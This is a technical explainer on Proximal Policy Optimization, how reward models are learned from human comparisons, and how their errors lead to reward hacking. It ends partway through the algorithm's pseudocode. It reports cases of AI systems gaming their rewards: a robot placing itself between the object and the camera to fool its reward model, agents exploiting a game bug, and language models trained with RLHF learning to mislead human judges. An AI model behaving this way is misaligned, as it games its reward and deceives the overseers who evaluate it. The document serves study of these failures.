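# Proximal Policy Optimization on safety-relevant tasks, and how errors in the reward model change the result

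## Policies, rewards and the kinds of task considered

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that led to higher rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that limit how far behaviour can change in one update. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

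Researchers have applied PPO to steering boats, easing traffic, setting lockdown rules and training chatbots to avoid harmful answers. In tasks like these, someone has to express "safe" or "acceptable" as a number, and that number is rarely quite right. PPO trains a policy to score highly, so it also tends to find behaviours that score higher than they should. How much harm follows depends on what those behaviours are and how strongly training favours them.

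### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation the program faces at a given moment, and an *action* is something it can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the program receives a reward. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

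A delivery robot on a narrow pavement meets a pedestrian coming towards it. The state is the position and speed of both. The robot can give way, pass slowly, or squeeze past. Before training on any safety signal, it very rarely squeezes past. People who watch such encounters would rank squeezing past last, but they have seen hardly any examples of it, and a network trained to imitate their judgements mistakenly gives it a high score. Most questions about PPO and faulty rewards concern how training on such a score changes the robot's behaviour.

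Rewards arrive over time, and Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, note that an attractive action can have long-term repercussions. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

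Here $R$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what happens when the policy runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Squeezing past saves the robot a few seconds immediately but may cause a collision several steps later. The risk of collision can outweigh the time saved only if the reward function penalizes collisions and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

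### True rewards and their stand-ins

The *true reward* is the score that reflects what people want. Usually nobody can observe it or write it down in full. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer would still have to weigh them against each other. So training uses a *proxy reward*, any score that stands in for the true one. A *reward model* is a proxy that a neural network has learned from human or machine judgements.

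This makes it hard to measure the damage a bad proxy does, since the measurement needs the true reward. In simulators, researchers usually write two reward functions, train on one and keep the other for scoring. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large, more robust reward model as the true reward and trained the policy on a smaller one. They did not train a policy on the large model directly, because they found that it too could be exploited with enough optimisation pressure. Researchers therefore choose which reward to treat as the true one, and their choices can differ between studies of the same task. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, reasoning from the position of a patient who struggles to pay.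 Laidlaw and colleagues describe the reverse, with patient health as the true reward and a proxy that favours spending less on insulin, so "true reward" refers to different quantities in the two papers' results on this task.

### Base policies and KL divergence

The *base policy* is the policy that training starts from or is designed to stay close to. For a language model, this is normally the model before reinforcement learning. Control policies more often start from random parameters, so a researcher who wants a base policy has to supply one. For their traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard model of how people drive.

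To keep a policy near its base, one needs a measure of how far it has moved. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For a single state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose a robot can only stop or go. The base policy stops with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. After training, each action has probability 0.5. With natural logarithms, stopping contributes $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.9) \approx -0.29$ and going contributes $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.80$, so the divergence is about 0.51. It would be zero if the two policies were identical.

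The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and putting the base policy first gives about 0.37 for the same numbers. It is also larger when the new policy favors an action that was rare under the base policy. If the base policy had gone only once in a hundred times, the same move to 0.5 would have produced a divergence of about 1.61, roughly three times as much. If the base policy never takes an action and the new policy sometimes does, the divergence is infinite. A penalty on KL divergence is therefore relevant to the delivery robot, because the base policy hardly ever chooses the overrated action.

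### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. Most authors agree on this, but their exact definitions differ, and the differences affect which conclusions a result supports.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two earns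 twice the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are considered, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Nearly every practical proxy reward is therefore hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy produced by training will be good, bad or disastrous.

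Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the base policy. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy sets a usable threshold for bad performance. The threshold is lenient where the base policy is poor, since a trained policy could beat it and still fall far short of what people wanted.

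*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a more local definition, in which hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some state. The delivery robot's reward model fits this definition well, but the definition only requires an error in the score, not a change in behaviour. A proxy that overrated every action in every state by the same large amount would meet it and, in a task that never ends, leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The overestimate does harm when it scores a bad action above a good one and the policy tries the bad action often enough for training to reinforce it.

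### Control, moral decisions and harmless answers

Researchers can measure true reward most directly in physical and public-policy control tasks. Pan and colleagues assembled a set of simulators for studying faulty rewards, and several later papers reuse them.

| Task | What the policy observes | What it controls | What the reward has to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Position and speed of each automated car and of its nearest neighbours ahead and behind | Acceleration of the automated cars, which share the road with simulated human drivers | Short journeys and smooth driving |
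| Epidemic | Daily test results, but not the true number of infections | Whether to raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, on a five-stage scale | Public health, the economy and political cost |
| Insulin | The last four hours of glucose readings and doses | The insulin dose, every five minutes | The patient's health and the price of treatment |

The goals in the last column are easy to understand but hard to weigh against each other. A designer must choose a number for how many minutes of commuting one hard acceleration is worth, or how much unrest a given fall in hospital admissions is worth, and PPO will act on that number in situations the designer never pictured. Pan and colleagues used PPO for traffic and the epidemic but a different algorithm for insulin, so their insulin result is evidence about faulty rewards in general and not about PPO.

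Robots and vehicles pose the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Meyer and colleagues used PPO to steer a simulated boat along a planned path blocked by obstacles, where following the path strictly led to collisions. They gave the policy information about its own reward function, which allowed its strategy to range from rigid path-keeping to extreme avoidance. Depending on the strategy, it succeeded in between 84 and 100 per cent of episodes. The choice of strategy was up to the researchers, because the physics of the boat does not determine how much detour a given reduction in risk is worth. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone rewarded for network coverage hovers near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The designer presumably also wanted the drone to return safely, but rewarded only coverage.

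In decision environments with moral labels, the designer of a game or simulated world marks certain acts as wrong, such as theft or injury, while the agent still has an ordinary task to finish. The reward has to reflect both progress on the task and wrongdoing. A list of forbidden acts is not enough, because taking someone's knife may be theft in one scene and save a person in another. To combine everything into a single score, the designer must also decide how much worse one wrong is than another and whether any amount of progress can make up for a wrong, and people disagree about both.

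With language models, the reward must reflect whether an answer is harmless, and usually also whether it is helpful. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the standard terms apply. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer. There is typically no next state, because in the standard set-up the answer does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$. A reward model scores the complete answer, and training subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), on the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, uses the same objective.

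No known formula measures how harmful a paragraph of text is. Word lists flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones, because a nurse asking about overdoses and a poisoner may use the same words. A model that refuses every request would also score very well if the reward measured only harmlessness. For these reasons, designers of language-model training mostly learn the reward from comparisons between answers instead of writing it themselves, as designers of control systems mostly do.

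### Written and learned proxies

A reward can be wrong because somebody wrote it badly or because a network learned it badly. Pan and colleagues sort errors in hand-written rewards into three types. A designer may give the right quantities the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong quantity, or measure the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways and pushes the queues into side streets. An example of the second type is using average speed as a substitute for journey time, which works reasonably well while cars drive roughly as people do but works poorly once a policy learns to hold cars back on an on-ramp. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trace many badly written rewards to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up, as when a racing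 agent circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes.

Errors in a learned reward model arise differently, because the model generalises from the judgements it was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues note that such models often fail outside the range of behaviour in their training data. In two reported examples, a learned reward favoured behaviour that no programmer had explicitly rewarded. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. Pan and colleagues describe an agent in the game Pong that kept the ball going back and forth instead of winning.

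Some failures have little to do with the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from training environments with loopholes, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, some of Pan and colleagues' game-playing agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could "survive" indefinitely without firing a shot. Fixing this kind of failure means repairing the simulator.

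PPO makes no distinction between written and learned rewards. In the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues the reward enters the policy update through the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action scored than the policy's expected score in that state. The basic one-step ingredient is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $V$ is the prediction of future reward by a second network, the *critic*. Nothing in this expression records where $r_t$ came from. If the score for squeezing past is too high, the estimated advantage will be too high as well, whether a programmer forgot to charge for closeness or a network misread a handful of examples. PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive for large changes within one update, but it does not check whether the change is in the right direction.

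Much of the evidence from control tasks concerns written proxies. All nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues constructed are written, as are four of the five in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose language-model task uses a learned one. These experiments are good evidence about how optimisation affects a policy when the reward contains a given error, because the researchers introduced the error and can score the outcome against a known alternative. They are much weaker evidence about how often learned reward models err, or where. An epidemic reward that omits political cost omits it in every state, and anyone can find the omission by reading the formula. The delivery robot's reward model may be accurate on every encounter its annotators saw and wrong only about an action they almost never saw, and that error can't be found by reading a formula.

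## How a reward model is learned from human judgements, and where its errors come from

A reward model for the delivery robot can be trained on pairs of short clips in which the robot meets a pedestrian. A person watches both clips and picks the better one. For a language model, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. The person never gives a score, so the network must learn scores that would explain the choices.

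### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of A, which for a clip is the sum of the scores of its steps. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Chess ratings similarly use the difference in points between two players to predict who will win.

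Suppose the network assigns a score of 1.5 to a clip in which the robot gives way and 0.5 to a clip in which it passes slowly. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers giving way is 0.73. Training uses the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one pair is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. If the person preferred giving way, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person preferred passing slowly, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. Training repeats this over all the pairs.

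If ten people judge this pair and eight prefer giving way, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one option, which can differ a lot from how much is at stake. Suppose 95 per cent of people prefer a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, and 95 per cent prefer a refusal over instructions for making a poison. Taken by itself, each pair gives the same gap of about 2.94.

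The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. With language models, the added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. This doesn't change which answer to a given prompt scores highest, but it means the raw score can't be read as a safety rating. A score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable, and when both answers in a pair are dangerous, people still choose one of them as better.

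In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the spread to small datasets and the randomness of training. Some of it may only reflect different zero points on the models' scoring scales, which would be harmless. Disagreement about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt would be better evidence that the models are unreliable.

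### Learning from comparisons in games and robot simulators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to deep reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid each task's own reward from the learner. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped it. A typical choice took three to five seconds. The reward network learned from these choices while the policy trained on the network's scores, and the contractors kept judging new clips of the policy's behaviour.

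Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500. On the robot tasks, the trained policies came close to policies trained on the true reward. Results in the games were more mixed, and with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which were made in under an hour.

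Christiano and colleagues ran each experiment with human labels only once. They trained their policies with trust region policy optimization and advantage actor-critic, so their results are not direct evidence about PPO. Their method of fitting the reward has since become standard in PPO training.

The formula also includes a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make occasional mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This keeps one careless click from forcing a large change in the scores.

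### Wrong labels and real disagreement

Random labelling errors do less damage than errors that depend on the content. Suppose 95 per cent of people prefer giving way, but a fifth of all labels are flipped at random. Giving way then wins 77 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21, though the ranking stays the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. But if tired annotators pick the longer answer whenever both are complicated, collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's mistake.

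Nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 39 per cent of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48 per cent of SHP, a third dataset. A flag does not confirm that a label is wrong. The count of examples for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is exactly twice the number of pairs in that dataset, which suggests that the researchers treated each answer as separately good or bad. An annotator who picks the better of two poor answers has not called it good, so some of the flags may come from this conversion rather than careless annotators.

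People also disagree because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which better procedures can fix, from disagreement that reflects annotators' own beliefs and experience. Both seem to be common. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.75, so unclear instructions had caused some of the disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels that language models produced with human guidance matched the original human labels on 87 per cent of uncontroversial pairs and 77 per cent of potentially controversial ones.

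If half the annotators strongly prefer a cautious answer and the other half strongly prefer a direct one, the fitted Bradley–Terry model has no gap between the two answers' rewards, the same result as if every annotator were indifferent.

### What "alignment resistance" measures

A reward model can disagree with many of the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, using two open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The model trained only on other data gave the higher score to the answer the human had chosen in 57 per cent of pairs. The model also trained on HH-RLHF did so in 74 per cent, and the paper calls the remaining 26 per cent *alignment resistance*.

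The 26 per cent is the share of all pairs in the dataset on which the trained reward model ranks the two answers against the human label. The paper's abstract applies the figure to "portions of the dataset" where labels from a language model disagreed with the human ones, but the calculation in the body covers all the pairs. In 18 per cent of pairs, both the earlier reward model and the trained one disagreed with the human label. In another 8 per cent, the earlier model agreed with it and further training reversed the ranking.

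Some of this 26 per cent probably reflects poor human labels rather than errors by the reward models. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo grade the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its grades agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models had followed that label, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where both had gone against it. Alternatively, the reward models and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias, and Revel and colleagues warn about the circularity of using language models to check language models. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the two answers as equal in 73 per cent of all pairs, which suggests that many of these choices were close to arbitrary. The study did not train a policy on either reward model, so we can't tell from it how much the 26 per cent would matter for behaviour.

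### Flaws that the judges miss

Annotators sometimes agree with each other and are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text. People accepted roughly four in ten of the model's wrong answers even before it was trained with reinforcement learning.

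Programmers in the same study had ten minutes per program and could run the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). A reward model that predicted these verdicts perfectly would still favour code that handles easy cases but fails on hard ones. More verdicts of the same kind would not fix this, though giving the judges more time or better tools might. When Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models on rewards built to imitate such judgements, people accepted wrong answers more often than before the training.

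### Two criteria in one label

A single choice between two answers often has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a user asks a risky question, and nine in ten annotators choose a detailed reply over a refusal when asked which is more helpful, but nine in ten choose the refusal when asked which is less harmful. If 60 per cent of the labels come from the helpfulness question, the detailed reply wins 58 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.32 points higher. If the proportions are reversed, the refusal scores 0.32 points higher. The reward model's caution on such questions therefore depends on how many labels of each kind happen to be in the training data.

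The two OpenAssistant models show how much the training data can matter. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a text adds to its score when the other features stay fixed. The model trained on question answering, summaries and general instructions scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. After training on HH-RLHF, the difference was 2.09 points in favour of harmless texts.

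Clear guidelines help, but they're hard to state. To turn GPT-4 Turbo's grades into choices, Revel and colleagues needed a rule for when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In a footnote, they describe the rule as putting helpfulness first, but then explain that a less helpful but less harmful answer wins, which puts harmlessness first.

### Features that happen to go with good behaviour

A reward model can predict people's choices from features that people don't care about. Detailed answers tend to be long, so length predicts which answer an annotator will pick, and the model may learn to score length itself. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier case in which training with a reward model learned from Stack Exchange upvotes led to long, lower-quality answers. Tone can have a similar effect. When Revel and colleagues had a language model restyle a sample of HH-RLHF answers while keeping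 their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and changes in how positive the text sounded were the only significant cause they found.

Reward model errors can be studied more closely in robot simulators, where the true reward is known. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks. They labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

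| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | What the robot did with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 97% | 10% | 83% | Folded its arm and spun |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% | Moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% | Turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch |

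In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one. Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward, so the failures came from errors in that reward.

In the feeding task, for example, suppose the spoon is $d$ centimetres in front of the mouth, with $d$ negative behind it. The correct reward is $-|d|$, which falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. Almost all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where $d$ and $|d|$ are equal, so a reward of $-d$ fits those attempts just as well. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is $-10$ and the learned one is $+10$.

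More attempts recorded from behind the head would have helped here. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues improved performance drastically by removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds.

### When the policy leaves the data behind

The feeding robot's reward model was accurate on the states in its data, but training then drove the robot to states outside that data. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. This distribution changes as the policy learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour may have to score later behaviour of a kind that nobody judged. The same thing happens with language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the trained policy may produce answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

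Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training and not updating the reward model as the policy changed. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some avoided losing points but did not score any, much like the Pong agent mentioned earlier. The labels came from the game's real score, so careless or biased annotators can't explain the failure. The agents failed because the comparisons, though correct, covered the wrong part of the game.

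Christiano and colleagues normally kept asking for new comparisons throughout training. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest came later, at a gradually falling rate. This still leaves gaps in what the labels cover. Human labels did slightly worse than the same number of synthetic ones on most of the Atari games, and they suggest that contractors working at uneven speeds may have left too many labels bunched in narrow parts of the game.

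### Why safety data are especially thin

A base policy that behaves reasonably well rarely does anything severe. Suppose the delivery robot squeezes past a pedestrian once in every thousand encounters. A dataset of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 clips, and about ten of them will show it squeezing past, so one wrong label matters much more than it would among thousands of examples. Only about one in 200 such datasets would contain a pair in which both clips show it, which would let annotators directly compare a near miss with a collision. If the robot squeezed past once in 100,000 encounters, nine in ten datasets would contain no examples. The reward model would still score the action, but the score would depend on how the network generalises from other actions.

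Short clips make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. That is sensible for Pong, but if a robot speeds up towards a blind corner, a two-second clip may end before anyone steps out, and the faster robot can look better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons of whole trajectories, partly to avoid relying on a doubtful model of how people judge fragments. Whole trajectories give the consequences time to appear, but each judgement takes longer, so the same budget buys fewer.

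Language-model developers can look for dangerous cases by writing prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. This gives far more examples than waiting for them to occur. But if the base model refuses nearly every such prompt, many pairs will contain two refusals, and annotators will choose between them on politeness. The prompts also cover only the kinds of harm their writers thought of.

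## How PPO updates a policy, and why its objective is clipped

PPO uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy over several rounds of training. In each round, the current policy acts for a while, and PPO estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. PPO differs from earlier methods mainly in how it limits the size of that change.

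### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A *policy gradient* is an estimate of how to change them so that the return goes up:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big]$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and the average is over the recorded steps. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which changing $\theta$ makes the recorded action more probable. The update moves $\theta$ in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and it moves $\theta$ further when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

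Suppose the delivery robot gives way with probability 0.7, passes slowly with probability 0.2 and squeezes past with probability 0.1. In one encounter it passes slowly, and the estimated advantage is 1.5. For simplicity, assume the policy has one adjustable number per action, which the softmax function converts to a probability. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the probability of passing slowly from 0.20 to 0.24 and lowers that of giving way from 0.70 to 0.66. The probability of squeezing past also rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103, although the robot didn't try it. Such side effects can be much larger in a real network, where each parameter affects behaviour in many states.

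### The critic and the advantage estimate

PPO cannot observe advantages directly, so it estimates them using a critic $V$, which it trains by squared error. The one-step estimate from earlier, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, uses only one real reward, so it inherits any error in the critic's next prediction. Adding up all the rewards from step $t$ onward and subtracting $V(s_t)$ relies less on the critic, but it attributes the effects of later chance events to the action.

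*Generalised advantage estimation* is a compromise between these:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step term remains, and with $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the full discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. For example, a three-step encounter with $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 1 and 6, and critic predictions of 5, 6 and 4 gives $\delta$ values of 1.4, −1.4 and 2. The estimated advantage of the first action is then 1.40 with $\lambda = 0$, 1.76 with $\lambda = 1$, and 1.67 with the common setting of 0.95. If recording stops before the task ends, the critic's prediction for the last state replaces the unrecorded rewards.

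### Reusing data with the probability ratio

The policy gradient is only correct for data from the current policy, and the policy changes after the first gradient step on a batch. Schulman and colleagues note that taking many steps on the same data is hard to justify and often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Reusing each batch would save time, however, because running a simulator or generating text is slow.

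A partial correction uses the *probability ratio*, written $\rho_t$ here because $r_t$ already stands for the reward:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ collected the data. If it passed slowly in 20 per cent of encounters and the updated policy would do so in 24 per cent, each recorded slow pass is weighted by the ratio, 1.2. $L$ is the *surrogate objective*, which replaces the real return and can be computed without new data. Before the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of $L$ is the ordinary policy gradient.

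$L$ does not limit how much the policy changes. In the robot example, ten gradient steps on that one encounter raise the probability of passing slowly from 0.20 to 0.79, even though the advantage of 1.5 may have been due to chance.

The ratio also leaves part of the problem uncorrected. A theorem of Kakade and Langford from 2002, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, restate, gives the exact difference in return between a new policy $\pi'$ and an old one $\pi$:

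$$J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The average on the right is taken over the new policy's occupancy measure. The surrogate uses the ratio to reweight actions to match the new policy, but its states still come from the old one. If the new policy makes a robot pass pedestrians slowly more often, the robot will spend more time close to them, and the old data contain few such states. The surrogate therefore becomes less reliable as the new policy moves further from the old one.

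### TRPO's limit on KL divergence

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the method of that name, TRPO, which maximises the surrogate under an explicit limit on the change:

$$\max_\theta\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

The policies that satisfy the limit form the *trust region*, where the surrogate should still be reasonably accurate. The $\delta$ in this constraint is unrelated to the $\delta_t$ in the advantage estimate.

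The theory behind TRPO suggests subtracting a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the penalty coefficient as $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplier is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. TRPO instead limits the average divergence over the recorded states. Schulman and colleagues add that no single penalty coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem.

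To enforce the limit $\delta$, TRPO first approximates the average divergence near the old parameters as $\tfrac12 (\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})^\top F (\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the policy is to each pair of parameters. It then solves $Fv = g$ for a direction $v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate. For a network with a million parameters, $F$ would have a trillion entries, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors. The longest step within the approximate limit is $\sqrt{2\delta / v^\top F v}$ times $v$. Because the actual divergence may still exceed $\delta$, TRPO then runs a line search. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this search as backtracking, which means shortening the step until the actual divergence is within the limit.

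### The clipped objective

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is never higher than the unclipped surrogate.

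| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient from this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Inside the band | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | Outside the band | Zero above $1+\epsilon$. Below $1-\epsilon$, still raises the probability |
| Negative | Inside the band | Lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | Outside the band | Zero below $1-\epsilon$. Above $1+\epsilon$, still lowers the probability |

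A sample's gradient vanishes only when the ratio has left the band in the direction that increases the unclipped term. With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. With the same advantage and a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 1.0 and 1.6. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back up.

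An update can move a sample's ratio the wrong way because other samples share the same parameters. Without the minimum, clipping could remove that sample's gradient when the ratio needed correcting. Wang and colleagues tried clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

The clipping range is relative to an action's old probability. An action with probability 0.2 can rise to 0.24 before clipping removes the gradient, while one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. An action whose old probability is above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so the upper limit doesn't affect it.

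### One round of training

The full algorithm alternates between collecting data and taking gradient steps on it:

```
initialise policy parameters θ and critic parameters φ
repeat until training ends:
    θ_old ← θ
    run policy θ_old in N copies of the environment for T steps each
    for each recorded step, from last to first:
        δ_t      ← r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
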